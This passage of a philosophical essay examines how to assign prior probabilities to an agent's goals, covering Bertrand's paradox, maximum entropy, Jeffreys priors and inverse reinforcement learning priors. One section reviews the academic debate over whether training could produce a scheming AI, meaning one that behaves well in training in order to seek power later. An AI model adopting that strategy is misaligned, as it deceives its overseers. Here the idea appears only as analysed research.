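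To fix this, Huemer proposes indifference over something that explains the sequence, here the stranger's constant chance of acting kindly. If the stranger has been kind in all nine meetings so far, the probability of kindness at the next is 10/11. Smithson replies that a process might behave one way up to a certain moment and another way ever after, as a patient swindler does. Until that moment, the evidence can't distinguish it from a stable process. If the two start out equally likely, the probability that the pattern continues tends to one half, however long the run has been.

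### Counting the goals of AI systems

The patient swindler has a counterpart in AI safety, where researchers have been arguing about this same use of lists. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether an advanced AI system might be a schemer, meaning one that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. The training is stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network's internal numbers in many small steps so that the network earns more reward.

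His counting argument starts from the systems that would earn high reward. Suppose training rewards a system for collecting gold coins. A system that isn't scheming has to want something close to that, such as the coins, something that almost always goes with them, or the reward. A schemer can want nearly anything, such as to maximize paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, and it will collect coins during training so that it can pursue that goal afterwards. In this sense there are "more" schemers than non-schemers among the systems that do well, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

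Carlsmith calls this version the strict counting argument and does not rest his case on it, because it works only if training is about equally likely to pick any of the individual systems, and he sees no good reason to assume that. He compares it to predicting where a man called Bob will eat. If there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, counting restaurants suggests he will eat Chinese food. But Bob may prefer Mexican food, and someone who doesn't know his tastes will be tempted to spread her probabilities more evenly over cuisines. Mr X and Mrs Y disagree in the same way. Carlsmith sorts well-performing systems into four classes, one of which is schemers. The probability of scheming is 25 per cent if the four classes are equally likely, 50 per cent if "scheming" and "not scheming" are equally likely, and close to 100 per cent if all individual goals are equally likely.

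He adds that counting goals doesn't account for how strongly training selects among them. Most arrangements of car parts are not a car, but people who set out to build cars succeed. Even if there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of training could halve the number of remaining goals, 100 steps would overcome the disadvantage, and a very large training run may have more than a million steps.

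He is persuaded by a weaker version, the "hazy" counting argument, which he calls "unprincipled and informal". There seem to be many ways for a system to end up scheming and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong account of why training would avoid them. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a coherently goal-directed system that understands its situation. This matches the equal division over four classes only by coincidence, since he reached it by weighing many other considerations.

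Belrose and Pope (2024) reject both versions in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They build a parallel argument whose conclusion is known to be false. A network that has learned the general rule behind its training examples must give particular answers to new questions, while one that has only memorised the examples can give any answers. There are therefore vastly more ways to memorise than to generalise, so by this argument training should produce networks that memorise.

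Their example is adding four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999 to the power of 100 million ways to match pairs with sums. Fitting 992 training examples barely reduces that number, and the share of the remaining functions that get even half of the new sums right is too small for standard software to compute. Yet networks trained on those examples learn to add. Networks that fail to generalize also exist. Other researchers have deliberately produced some that do almost perfectly on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones, and these often lie close to the networks that ordinary training finds.

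Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, and make the same point about dice as Norton. They also consider Huemer's restriction, which might allow counting goals but not behaviours, since goals explain behaviour. They answer that an AI system's goals may not explain anything. The system may have learned habits that different situations trigger, and "goal" may only be a convenient label for the pattern. If so, the habits are more basic than the goal, and indifference over goals fails Huemer's test. This doubt is reasonable for a neural network but harder to sustain for the stranger, whose intention to rob the observer may explain why she is waiting by the door.

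The parallel with memorising refutes the strict argument only in its simplest form, where every function that fits the training examples counts once. In a later comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes argues that they counted the wrong things. Counting programs instead of functions gives simple functions more weight. Suppose a program occupies the first L places on a tape of N binary digits and the rest of the tape can contain anything. Then 2^(N−L) tapes run that program, a fraction 2^(−L) of all tapes, so a program one digit shorter has twice the share. A general rule for addition takes far fewer digits than 100 million separate answers, so this count correctly predicts that networks generalise. Byrnes thinks it still leaves room for schemers, because "pursue whatever goal happens to be written next" is also a short instruction.

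Belrose later helped develop an alternative to counting functions. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates how large a region of a network's possible settings produces behaviour similar to that of a given trained network. Its results fit the hypothesis that networks generalise mainly because simple functions take up more of this space. A count of functions would predict memorising instead. Measuring settings is better because it is closer to what training does. Applying this measure to scheming would be difficult, though, because a schemer and an honest system behave alike in training, so a region defined by similar behaviour might contain both.

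Once goals are weighted in this way, counting them may add little. A reviewer of Belrose and Pope's essay supports this doubt with an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023). They trained an agent in a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of to the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games corrected this. A vast number of odd goals would also have fitted the altered games, but the agent acquired none of them. Byrnes replies that such a simple agent could not have schemed. A capable schemer would also have gone to the coin, whatever it wanted. The experiment is therefore good evidence against counting odd goals equally, but weak evidence about systems that know they are in training.

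The dispute continued in May 2026 with the post *counting arguments in ai safety*, which argues that the share of friendly goals depends on how one lays out the space of possible minds, much as Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on a Mercator map. One commenter replies that friendly goals will be a tiny fraction of almost any space that nobody has rigged in their favour, so the choice of layout hardly matters. The author calls this a counting argument about counting arguments, with the same weakness, and offers a parallel from biology. Of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps very few would give it legs, yet animals that intelligent generally have legs because the process that made them favoured legs. The author still grants that a count is some evidence, though weaker the further it is from how training works.

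*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that informal arguments from misaligned goals have mostly not convinced opponents. A growing number of theorists have therefore turned to theorems meant to show that artificial agents will seek power because it is useful for so many purposes. If the conclusion held for every possible goal, it would avoid the problem of lists, because the prediction would be the same however one divided the goals. If a theorem covers only most goals, one still has to decide how to weigh them.

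The number of goals that could lead to scheming is a good reason to consider it possible and to look for it, but it doesn't support any particular probability. Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Even if their attack on indifference succeeds, it only removes one reason for a high probability. To support a very low one, they need evidence that training works against scheming. They mention some briefly, for example that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle cue. Such evidence about the process is worth more than any count of goals, both here and in the case of the stranger.

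### Signs of a bad list

An observer without such evidence must still list some goals, and she can at least avoid the worst lists. The easiest fault to find is a pair of items that differ only in wording. If she has listed both "harm" and "hostility", she can check whether the stranger would act differently under each, and whether trusting the stranger would turn out differently. If neither would differ, she has listed one goal twice and should merge the two. Robbery and sabotage are separate goals by this test, since a robber and a saboteur behave differently, and she may want both on the list when interpreting what the stranger does.

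A mistake that is harder to notice is describing one side in finer detail than the other. Someone worried about crime can name a dozen ways a stranger might hurt her but may never have thought about the ways a stranger might be kind. Carlsmith's examples of what a schemer might want have the same imbalance, since one could keep adding household objects to paperclips and staples indefinitely. A simple precaution is to assign one third each to help, ignoring and harm before dividing them further, so that robbery and sabotage get one sixth each. The thirds may still be wrong, but adding detail later won't change them unnoticed.

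She can also divide the list in several sensible ways and see whether her decision changes. With payoffs of +10, +1 and −10, it changes as soon as she names a second kind of harm. With +100, +1 and −10, refusing becomes the better choice only if she names at least eleven kinds of harm and a single kind of help, so she needn't worry much about her list.

Finally, a list may have no item for goals that nobody has thought of. This amounts to giving them a probability of zero, which Bayes' rule can never raise. Huemer considers the similar case of explanations that nobody has yet imagined, and suggests that when one turns up, a reasoner should adopt the probabilities she would have had if she had known of it from the start. It is easier to include "something else" in the list in advance, but the decision then depends on the observer's guess about goals she can't name. Suppose "something else"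 becomes a fourth goal with a probability of one quarter, and u is the average payoff of trusting a stranger who has such a goal. Trust is then worth (1 + u)/4, so she should trust the stranger only if u is above −1. If she instead gives "something else" 10 per cent and divides the rest equally, u need only be above −3.

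## Choosing a scale for goals that vary by degree

Lists suit goals that differ in kind, but many goals differ in degree. A stranger who cares about the observer may care a great deal, hardly at all or any amount in between. To spread probability over these amounts, the observer needs a parameterisation, which is a choice of the quantity used to describe them. She could use some number, its inverse or its logarithm. Probability spread evenly on one of these scales is uneven on the others.

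### Bertrand's chord problem

The standard example comes from the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. In 1888 he imagined an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circumference, and asked how likely a randomly drawn chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle) is to be longer than the triangle's side. The principle of indifference supports at least three answers.

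If one end of the chord is at a corner of the triangle and all directions from there are equally likely, the probability is 1/3, because the directions cover 180 degrees and the chord is longer than the side when it runs inside the triangle's 60-degree corner. If the chord's distance from the centre is equally likely to be anything up to the full radius, the probability is 1/2, because the chord is longer when it passes within half a radius of the centre. If the chord's midpoint is equally likely to fall anywhere inside the circle, the probability is 1/4, because the midpoints of the longer chords fill a circle with half the radius and a quarter of the area.

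The answers 1/2 and 1/4 differ only because they use different scales. If midpoints fall evenly over the area, the square of their distance from the centre is uniformly distributed, whereas if the distance itself is uniform, the midpoints crowd towards the centre. Bertrand concluded that the question was badly posed. In his view, telling someone to choose at random from infinitely many cases doesn't tell them enough.

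### The same problem for goals

Let k be how much the stranger values a unit of the observer's welfare relative to a unit of her own. At k = 1 she weights the two equally. At k = 10 she would give up almost ten units of her own welfare to gain the observer one. At k = 0.1 she would let the observer lose almost ten units to gain one herself. The observer knows only that k lies between 0.1 and 10.

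| Uniform in | Chance that k is above 1 | Mean of k |
|---|---|---|
| k | 9 / 9.9 = 91% | (0.1 + 10) / 2 = 5.05 |
| log k | log 10 / log 100 = 50% | 9.9 / log 100 = 2.15 |
| 1/k | 0.9 / 9.9 = 9% | log 100 / 9.9 = 0.47 |

The inverse 1/k also runs from 0.1 to 10, but k is above 1 only when 1/k is below 1, an interval of length 0.9 out of 9.9. On the logarithmic scale, k = 1 is exactly in the middle. The means in the lower rows come from integrating k against each distribution. For the distribution uniform in u = 1/k, the mean is the integral of 1/u from 0.1 to 10, divided by 9.9.

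Whether the observer should trust the stranger can depend on the choice of scale. Suppose that helping the observer, rather than ignoring him, would lower the stranger's own welfare by 18 units, and harming him would raise it by 5.5. With the payoffs used so far (+10 for help, +1 for being ignored and −10 for harm), help is worth 9 more to the observer than being ignored, and harm is worth 11 less. If k is the weight the stranger gives the observer's welfare relative to her own, she helps when 9k is more than 18, so k is above 2, and harms when 11k is less than 5.5, so k is below 1/2. Trusting her is worth +7.83 if k is uniform between 1/10 and 10, −7.53 if 1/k is uniform over that range, and +0.30 if log k is uniform. An observer who spreads probability evenly over whole reward functions must also choose a scale for every number in them.

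### Why entropy does not pick the scale

One might hope that maximum entropy would settle the matter by choosing whichever distribution has the most entropy. For a quantity x that varies continuously, the sum in Shannon's formula becomes an integral,

h = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx

where p(x) is the probability density. On an interval of width w, the uniform distribution has the highest value, log w. If the observer takes x to be k, the uniform distribution over k wins with log 9.9, or 2.29. If she takes x to be 1/k, the interval has the same width, so the uniform distribution over 1/k wins with the same 2.29. On that scale, the distribution that is uniform in k has an entropy of −0.41, though it still describes exactly the same beliefs about the stranger.

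Choosing a scale is another way of choosing a list, because she can cut the range into narrow cells and treat them as a list. If the cells are 0.1 wide in k, 9 of them lie below k = 1 and 90 above it, but if they are 0.1 wide in 1/k, those counts are reversed.

The remedy is the one that worked for lists. Relative entropy compares the density with a reference measure m(x):

H = −∫ p(x) log(p(x) / m(x)) dx

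Changing from k to 1/k multiplies both p and m by k², which leaves their ratio and H unchanged. But without constraints, maximizing H again just returns the reference measure m that the observer chose. A constraint only partly removes this dependence on m. If she learns that k averages 1, the probability that k is above 1 is 37 per cent when m is uniform in k, 29 per cent when it is uniform in log k, and 19 per cent when it is uniform in 1/k.

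Jaynes acknowledged in 1968 that for continuous quantities the results of maximum entropy depend on the choice of parameter, and said that a further principle was needed. His book chapter *Ignorance priors and transformation groups* calls the task of turning information into a unique prior the "as yet unfinished half of probability theory". Shackel and Rowbottom (2020) note in *Bertrand's paradox and the maximum entropy principle* that a reasoner can use relative entropy to revise a distribution she already has. In Bertrand's problem of choosing a random chord of a circle, however, she has no distribution to start with.

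### Jaynes's appeal to symmetry

In *The Well-Posed Problem*, Jaynes (1973) looked for the further principle in what a problem leaves unspecified. Bertrand did not specify the circle's size or position, or which way the observer faces. Jaynes reasoned that if Bertrand's question has a definite answer, it can't depend on any of these. A set of changes that turn a problem into an equivalent one is called a transformation group, and each kind of change restricts the distributions that a consistent reasoner can use.

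Jaynes imagined long straws tossed onto a circle on the floor, and described each chord by the position of its midpoint, at distance r from the centre. The distribution must not depend on the observer's orientation, so the density can depend only on r. It must also have the same form in a smaller circle with the same centre, since any straw that crosses the smaller circle also crosses the larger one. Only densities proportional to r^(q−2), for some positive number q, meet both conditions, which rules out the distribution that gives the answer 1/3. For these densities, the probability of a longer chord is (1/2)^q. Finally, if two circles of the same size overlap, one straw can make a chord in each, with different midpoints. The same distribution can hold in both circles only if q = 1, so the answer is 1/2.

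Jaynes and Charles Tyler tossed broom straws from a standing position onto a five-inch circle, and the chord lengths from 128 successful tosses closely fitted what Jaynes had predicted. He didn't think reasoning alone could guarantee this result, since a precise machine could produce any distribution of chords on a given circle. But he claimed that any other way of scattering the straws would give different results on different circles, and someone who can barely hit the circle lacks the skill to arrange that.

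Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, shows that the same symmetries can produce all three of Bertrand's answers. He imagines throwing a dart with a straw impaled on it, then turning the straw until the point where the dart landed is the midpoint of a chord. Moving the circle slightly leaves the midpoint in place but changes the chord, whereas with Jaynes's straws it leaves the chord's line in place but changes the midpoint. Requiring that the circle's position make no difference now gives q = 2 and a probability of 1/4.

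Spinning a needle on an axis gives the answer 1/3. Someone standing at the centre spins it, walks in the direction it points until she reaches the circumference, spins it again and draws a chord along the new direction. The directions she faces for the two spins are unrelated, so all pairs of angles are equally likely. Drory also tested a version in which he balanced a pointed stick upright on the circumference and let it fall. In 700 attempts, the stick fell across the circle 363 times and made a longer chord in 123 of them, or 34 per cent.

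Jaynes's straws and Drory's sticks confirm different answers, so neither experiment shows which is right when nothing more is known about the chord. Drory concludes that one must specify how the chord is selected before the symmetries have a definite mathematical meaning, and that Jaynes's method is then useful for finding the distribution. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi (2014), in *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox*, claim a unique solution, but only if one states the problem unambiguously and applies indifference at the level where the randomisation really happens.

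Shackel (2007), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, objects to Jaynes's use of straws. A straw that crosses several circles links their chords, so a chord in one circle determines a chord in another. Bertrand asked about any circle and mentioned no such link, so Shackel thinks Jaynes solved a narrower problem. He is also unconvinced by those who divide Bertrand's question into several clear ones, each with its own method of drawing chords. He argues that not knowing the method is more ignorance, which the principle of indifference is supposed to handle.

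Shackel argues that being indifferent between the methods as well, and averaging their answers, raises the same difficulty again, because it requires choosing a measure over all the possible measures. For k, the result depends on which priors are averaged. The three in the table give an average chance of 50 per cent that k is above 1. Adding a prior that is uniform in k², which by itself gives 99 per cent, raises the average to 62 per cent.

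Jaynes doubted that his method would work for a puzzle similar to the one about k. Richard von Mises supposed that a mixture of wine and water is at least half wine, and asked how likely it is to be at least three-quarters wine. If the wine's share of the mixture is uniform, the answer is 1/2. If the ratio of water to wine is uniform, it is 1/3. Jaynes suspected that such problems are so underspecified that no distribution can satisfy all the symmetries. The stranger's k is also a ratio, and the observer, unlike someone watching straws fall, doesn't know what process produced it.

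### Maximum entropy and the chords

Jaynes's 1973 paper mentions maximum entropy in its abstract but doesn't calculate the entropy of any distribution. Shackel and Rowbottom look for the probability distribution over chords with the highest entropy. Unlike line segments, which have length, sets of chords have no natural measure, so one has to map the chords onto something that does, such as angles or points in a disc. A suitable mapping can give the longer chords any probability from 0 to 1, and Shackel and Rowbottom consider all the distributions that such mappings produce.

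They find no unique maximum. A continuous distribution can have infinite entropy, and infinitely many of the candidate distributions do, so they tie for the maximum. Maximum entropy could still answer Bertrand's question if all the tied distributions gave the longer chords the same probability.

That leads to what Shackel and Rowbottom call the revenge paradox. If a distribution makes chords longer than the triangle's side more likely than not, exchanging those chords with all the others gives a distribution that makes them less likely than not, and its entropy is also infinite. So if all these distributions agree, the probability of a longer chord must be 1/2. By the same reasoning, the probability is 1/2 for chords less than half as long as the side, and 1/2 for chords between half the side and the full side. These two groups together make up the chords that are not longer, whose probability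 must also be 1/2, so 1/2 = 1/2 + 1/2, which is a contradiction.

Excluding infinite entropies still doesn't give a unique answer. If uniform distributions have the highest entropy, then uniform angles and uniform distances from the centre both qualify, but the first gives a probability of 1/3 and the second gives 1/2.

Whether this counts against maximum entropy depends on whether it is fair to admit every mapping that exchanges one set of values for another. The revenge paradox relies on exchanges that are impossible on a finite list. On the list "help, ignore, harm", nobody can exchange harm with "help or ignore" one for one, because one item can't be paired with two. On a continuous scale, every interval contains as many points as every other, so some exchange always exists. One swaps the values of k below 5 with those above 5, and another swaps the values below 9 with those above 9.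 An observer indifferent to all such exchanges would have to give every range of k a probability of 1/2, which is impossible. But she knows that strangers with k = 4.9 and k = 5.1 are nearly alike, so she has a good reason to reject an exchange that separates them and scatters the values near them.

The comparison of entropies is also doubtful. If the observer measures k in hundredths, the entropy of the uniform distribution rises from 2.29 to 6.90, although her beliefs haven't changed. Shackel and Rowbottom argue that excluding the infinite entropies leaves distributions more biased than the observer's ignorance warrants. Their conclusion would follow if entropies calculated with different measures were comparable. If the reference measure is fixed and its total over the range from 0.1 to 10 is finite, the entropy has a finite maximum, which exactly one distribution reaches.

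So the full class of mappings seems too much to demand. The revenge paradox depends on that demand, but the original paradox arises even under a narrower one, because the scales k, log k and 1/k all keep similar strangers close together and still give 91, 50 and 9 per cent. Two people with the same information can therefore arrive at different priors, contrary to what Jaynes hoped. This is not a problem for a user who admits that the reference measure is an assumption and can defend it.

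Other writers restrict the class differently. Gyenis and Rédei (2015), in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, work with Haar measures, which are uniform with respect to a group of symmetries. On a circle, for example, the Haar measure gives equal arcs equal probability. They take the paradox to show only that relabelling the possibilities doesn't always preserve such probabilities. According to *The Principles of Probability* (2025), indifference requires only that the distribution of chords look the same however one turns the circle. Any answer from 0 to 1 is consistent with that, so the principle can narrow the range of distributions without determining a single one. Shackel has since proposed his own solution in a 2024 book, also called *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, in which a more general principle about knowledge limits the cases where indifference applies.

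### Which symmetries goals have

A defence of any scale for k has to start by identifying which changes leave the observer's problem the same. One is a shift in the zero point of utility, which is arbitrary. If the observer adds 100 to every figure for her own welfare, neither the stranger's choices nor k changes, so this symmetry doesn't help to choose a scale for k.

Utility has no fixed unit either, and this matters more. If the observer halves the unit in which she counts her welfare, each unit is worth half as much to the stranger and k falls by half. If the choice of unit is arbitrary, the prior should have the same form before and after. For a change by any factor c this requires

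f(k) = c f(ck)

and the only densities that satisfy it for every c are proportional to 1/k, which means uniform in log k. Jaynes treated unknown scales in the same spirit in 1968.

This argument has two difficulties. First, the density 1/k has an infinite total over all positive numbers, so the observer has to set limits, and those limits depend on the unit. A range from 0.1 to 10 becomes 0.05 to 5 when she halves the unit. Second, if the unit is arbitrary, it makes no sense to ask whether k is above 1, because the answer changes with the unit. Once she fixes a unit, perhaps by counting both people's gains in dollars, the question makes sense, but she can no longer appeal to the freedom to change the unit.

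A different symmetry holds even when the unit is fixed. If someone values the observer's welfare at k times her own, she values her own at 1/k times the observer's, so exchanging the two people turns k into 1/k. If nothing else distinguishes them, k and 1/k should have the same distribution. A uniform prior over log k meets this condition, but uniform priors over k and over 1/k do not.

Other priors also stay the same when the parties are exchanged. The observer could make the share of the stranger's concern that goes to her, k/(1 + k), uniform, or she could give a half chance each to the priors uniform in k and in 1/k. Both give a 50 per cent chance that k is above 1. The first gives k a mean of 1.81 and makes trusting the stranger worth +0.41, the second gives 2.76 and +0.15, and the prior uniform in log k gives 2.15 and +0.30. With these payoffs, the exchange of parties is enough for her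 to decide whether to trust the stranger, even though it allows more than one prior. For anything that depends on the mean of k, she also needs a reason to treat equal ratios as equally likely, and the best one available is the argument from units.

The condition that the parties are otherwise alike holds for an arbitrator dividing a sum between two claimants she has never met. An observer who knows nothing about the claimants has no reason to expect her to favour either. The condition fails for the stranger, because she is one of the two parties. Most people give their own welfare more weight than that of someone they don't know, so an observer who knows this has a reason to put more than half of the probability below k = 1. The condition can also fail in the other direction, for instance if the agent is the observer's mother and gives the observer's welfare more weight than her own.

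The limits on k also need to be justified. In the example they are 0.1 and 10, which are symmetrical because each is the inverse of the other. If the observer lowers the bottom limit to 0.001 because she thinks a stranger might care about her that little, the chance that k is above 1 falls from 50 to 25 per cent on the logarithmic scale, and the value of trusting falls to −4.85. With a prior uniform in k, the same change makes almost no difference. A logarithmic scale also cannot include k = 0, which describes complete indifference, or negative values, which describe spite. An observer who takes these possibilities seriously has to add them as separate items, each with its own probability, and so needs a list again.

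### The Jeffreys prior

A further way to make the answer independent of the scale comes from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, who published it in *An invariant form for the prior probability in estimation problems* (1946). His rule starts from the behaviour model. The Fisher information, I(k), measures how much a single observation of behaviour can be expected to reveal about k. Formally, it is the variance of the rate at which the logarithm of the observation's probability changes with k. The Jeffreys prior is

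p(k) ∝ √I(k)

so values of k get more probability where a small difference in k makes a large difference to behaviour. If the observer switches to another variable φ, the information becomes I(k) × (dk/dφ)². Its square root changes by the same factor as a density does, so she arrives at the same beliefs from k, log k or 1/k.

To use the rule, she has to say how the stranger would behave. Suppose the stranger can keep one unit of welfare or give one to the observer, and gives it with probability

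P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(k − 1)))

where β measures how reliably she does what she prefers. For this model I(k) = β²P(1 − P). With β = 5, the Jeffreys prior gives a 54 per cent chance that k is above 1. With β = 1 it gives 78 per cent, and with β = 0.1, when her choices are almost random, 91. In that last case behaviour reveals about equally little at every value of k, so the prior is close to uniform in k.

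Even the choice of test affects the prior. If β is 1 and the stranger can instead keep two units or give one, the chance that k is above 1 rises from 78 to 85 per cent, even though the observer has learned nothing new about the stranger. This is hard to accept if the prior is supposed to describe what she knows about the stranger's goals, but easier if it is only a standard starting point for analysing a particular kind of data.

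According to Kass and Wasserman's *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, Jeffreys stopped regarding priors derived from formal rules as the unique representation of ignorance and came to think that people should choose them by convention. The review concludes that the problems with these rules are serious when samples are small. *Reference Analysis* (Bernardo, 2005) calls a related method "objective" only in the sense that its results depend on nothing but the assumed model and the observed data.

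In the trust decision, the observer is often least sure of the behaviour model. A patient swindler gives the unit away whenever anyone is watching, whatever the swindler's k. If the observer models every stranger this way, behaviour carries no information about k, so I(k) is zero throughout the range and the rule gives her no prior.

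## Checking what the prior says the agent will do

A prior over goals, combined with a behaviour model, implies probabilities for the agent's actions, and these are usually uneven even when the prior over goals is uniform. An observer can often judge these probabilities more easily than the prior itself. For example, she may have no opinion about how to spread probability over reward functions but still know that few strangers stop to talk to her. So it makes sense to work out the predictions before relying on the prior.

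Suppose the stranger is walking towards the observer. The stranger can walk on, which ends the encounter, or stop and then either help or harm the observer. Assume that her rewards for the three outcomes are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, and that she always acts to get the outcome she likes best. Each outcome is then equally likely to be her favourite. Two of the three require her to stop, so she stops with probability 2/3. If the observer applied indifference to the stranger's first action instead, the probability would be 1/2.

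The 2/3 figure is the same whether the rewards follow a uniform, normal or other distribution, because only their order matters. But it depends on how many outcomes each action makes available. If stopping gave the stranger nine things to choose from, the same reasoning would make stopping 90 per cent likely.

The observer can't give equal probabilities to the three goals and also to stopping and not stopping. If stopping has a probability of 1/2 and she divides that equally between help and harm, each gets 1/4 and ignoring gets 1/2. Huemer's restriction favours equal probabilities for the goals, because goals explain actions. The choice hardly affects her decision about trust, since help and harm still cancel and trusting is worth +0.33 if the goals are equally likely and +0.50 if stopping has a probability of 1/2. It would matter for a smaller decision, such as whether to put down her bags,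 if that were worth doing only when the chance of a conversation was above 60 per cent.

### Making every policy equally likely

The same thing happens in inverse reinforcement learning, where the usual uninformative prior makes all reward functions with values between −1 and 1 equally likely. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) calls this prior biased because some policies are optimal for more of these reward functions than others.

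Their proof uses an environment with two places, say a room and a garden. In the room, the agent can stay or go out for good. In the garden, it can sit or walk. A policy specifies a choice for each place, so there are four policies. If the agent is very patient, the reward for the single step of going out barely matters, and only the rewards for staying, sitting and walking do. The policy of staying in the room, and sitting if in the garden, is optimal when staying has a higher reward than sitting and sitting has a higher reward than walking. That is one of the six possible orders of three rewards, so this policy has a probability of 1/6. Lazzati and Metelli needed only this figure, since it differs from 1/4. The other policies' probabilities can be calculated the same way.

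| Policy | Flat prior over rewards | Even prior over policies |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the room (would sit in the garden) | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Stay in the room (would walk in the garden) | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Go out and sit | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Go out and walk | 1/3 | 1/4 |

Under the flat prior the agent goes out with probability 2/3, just as the stranger stops with probability 2/3.

The unevenness comes from the layout of the environment. Lazzati and Metelli also prove that the flat prior favours no deterministic policy when averaged evenly over all possible layouts, but in a particular layout the unevenness can be extreme. Suppose rewards depend only on where the agent is, and in each of two places it can stay or switch to the other. Switching for ever is optimal only if both places have the same reward, which has a probability of zero. This counts as bias by their definition, but the prediction seems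 right to me, because an agent that cares only about where it is has no reason to keep switching.

To remove the bias, they change which reward functions the prior covers. Any reward function can be written as

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′) + A(s, a)

Here V(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from state s onwards if it acts optimally, γ is the discount on later rewards, and p(s′|s, a) is the chance that action a leads from s to s′. The advantage A(s, a) is zero for the best action and negative for the others, and it measures what the agent loses by taking a once before going back to its best policy. Where the flat prior limits r, the new prior limits the other two quantities:

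|V(s)| ≤ C₁k and |A(s, a)| ≤ C₂

C₁ and C₂ are constants that the user chooses. The factor k depends on the optimal policy and equals |det(I − γP)|^(−1/n), where n is the number of states, I is the identity matrix and P holds the chances of moving between states under that policy. It is there to cancel a distortion. Converting values and advantages into rewards multiplies volumes by k^(−n), while the permitted range of V contributes (2C₁k)ⁿ. With m actions in each state, the volume of reward functions that make a given policy optimal is therefore

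(2C₁)ⁿ × C₂^(n(m−1))

which is the same for every deterministic policy. In the room and garden, each policy now has a probability of 1/4 and the agent goes out with probability 1/2.

Whether this is more neutral depends on what one counts. The even prior includes two policies for staying in the room that an onlooker could never tell apart. If she lists only what the agent would do, she has three items (stay, go out and sit, go out and walk), and the probability that it goes out is again 2/3. She still has to choose a list, but now it is a list of behaviours instead of goals.

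Making all policies equally likely also treats the agent's action in one state as independent of its action in every other, so seeing what it does in the room doesn't help predict what it would do in the garden. Most of us expect a person's choices in different situations to be related because they serve the same goal, which is why we attribute goals to people.

### Agents that sometimes choose the worse option

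Many behaviour models assume that the agent's choices are noisy, and under these models the flat prior makes odder predictions. In an example with one state and two actions, the agent picks each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. Lazzati and Metelli compare the set of rewards that would produce an even split between the actions with the set that would produce a one-third, two-thirds split. The sets have sizes 2 and 2 − log 2 (about 1.31), so the flat prior favours the even split.

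The prior also rules out a decisive agent, so an observer who thinks she has assumed nothing by using it has assumed that nobody has a strong preference. The two rewards can differ by at most 2, so the odds between the actions can't exceed e² to 1, and the agent never chooses either action more than 88 per cent of the time. Under the prior, there is an 80 per cent chance that the agent chooses each action between a quarter and three-quarters of the time.

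Lazzati and Metelli also have a version of their prior for this behaviour model. In it, the sets of rewards behind the policies all have the same size, provided that each policy gives every action at least some minimum probability. But noisy policies vary by degree, so, as in Bertrand's problem, "the same size for each" doesn't settle how to spread probability over them. With two actions, their prior is uniform in the logarithm of the odds. If the minimum probability is 1 per cent, this prior gives a 24 per cent chance that the agent picks each action between a quarter and three-quarters of the time. That chance would be 51 per cent if the probability of picking an action were itself uniform between 1 and 99 per cent.

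### What happens in a different environment

Even for a perfectly consistent agent, the prior makes the policies equally likely only in the environment it was built for. Suppose an agent can forever press a red button for a reward of x or a green button for a reward of y, and that being in another place gives a reward of z. In the original environment, neither button moves the agent, and the even prior gives each button a probability of 1/2. In the new environment, the green button moves the agent to the other place permanently, so a patient agent presses red only if x is greater than z.

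Lazzati and Metelli prove that the two buttons are no longer equally likely. With C₁ = 1 and C₂ = 2, their formulas give red a probability of 1/3. This is because their prior allows the reward of a rejected button to fall well below that of the preferred one, which lowers the average of x to −0.5 but leaves the average of z at zero. In this example, the flat prior gives each button a probability of 1/2 in both environments, so the prior they designed to be unbiased does worse than the one they wanted to replace.

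Building a new prior for each environment would be a strange way to describe belief, because what the stranger wants doesn't depend on whether the observer meets her in a narrow street or an open square. Lazzati and Metelli accept that such a prior may look odd, but reply that they don't assume anyone's rewards come from it. They use it as a mathematical tool for choosing a policy when the data leave many reward functions possible. That is a fair defence of their algorithm, but it doesn't help someone who needs probabilities for an agent's goals.

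The tool works by averaging. Given an expert's behaviour in one environment, they look for the policy in another environment that falls short of the optimum by as little as possible on average, over all the reward functions that fit the expert's behaviour. They show that one can find it by planning with the average of those reward functions, which they call the centroid. For a perfectly consistent expert, after rescaling, this is

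- 1 for the action the expert takes in a state it visits,
- 0 for any other action in such a state,
- 1/m for every action in a state the expert never visits.

Under the behaviour model above, it is log π(a|s) for a noisy expert who visits every state, where π(a|s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in state s.

In one simulation, the expert moves right a few squares on a ten-by-ten grid and stops. In the new grid, every move is reversed, so "right" moves the agent left. Under the policy that Lazzati and Metelli obtained from the centroid, the agent tries to repeat the expert's actions in the squares the expert visited. This policy closely resembles one they built to mimic the expert's pattern of squares and actions directly.

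If the expert had wanted to reach a place on the right, it would make sense to press "left" in the new grid. The centroid gives little weight to that possibility, because it rewards the expert's actions themselves. The simulation has no true goal to compare the result with, so it can't show that this is a mistake. It does show what kinds of goals the prior favors, and anyone who thinks people mostly walk to get somewhere has a reason to reject that prior.

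### An agent with random desires

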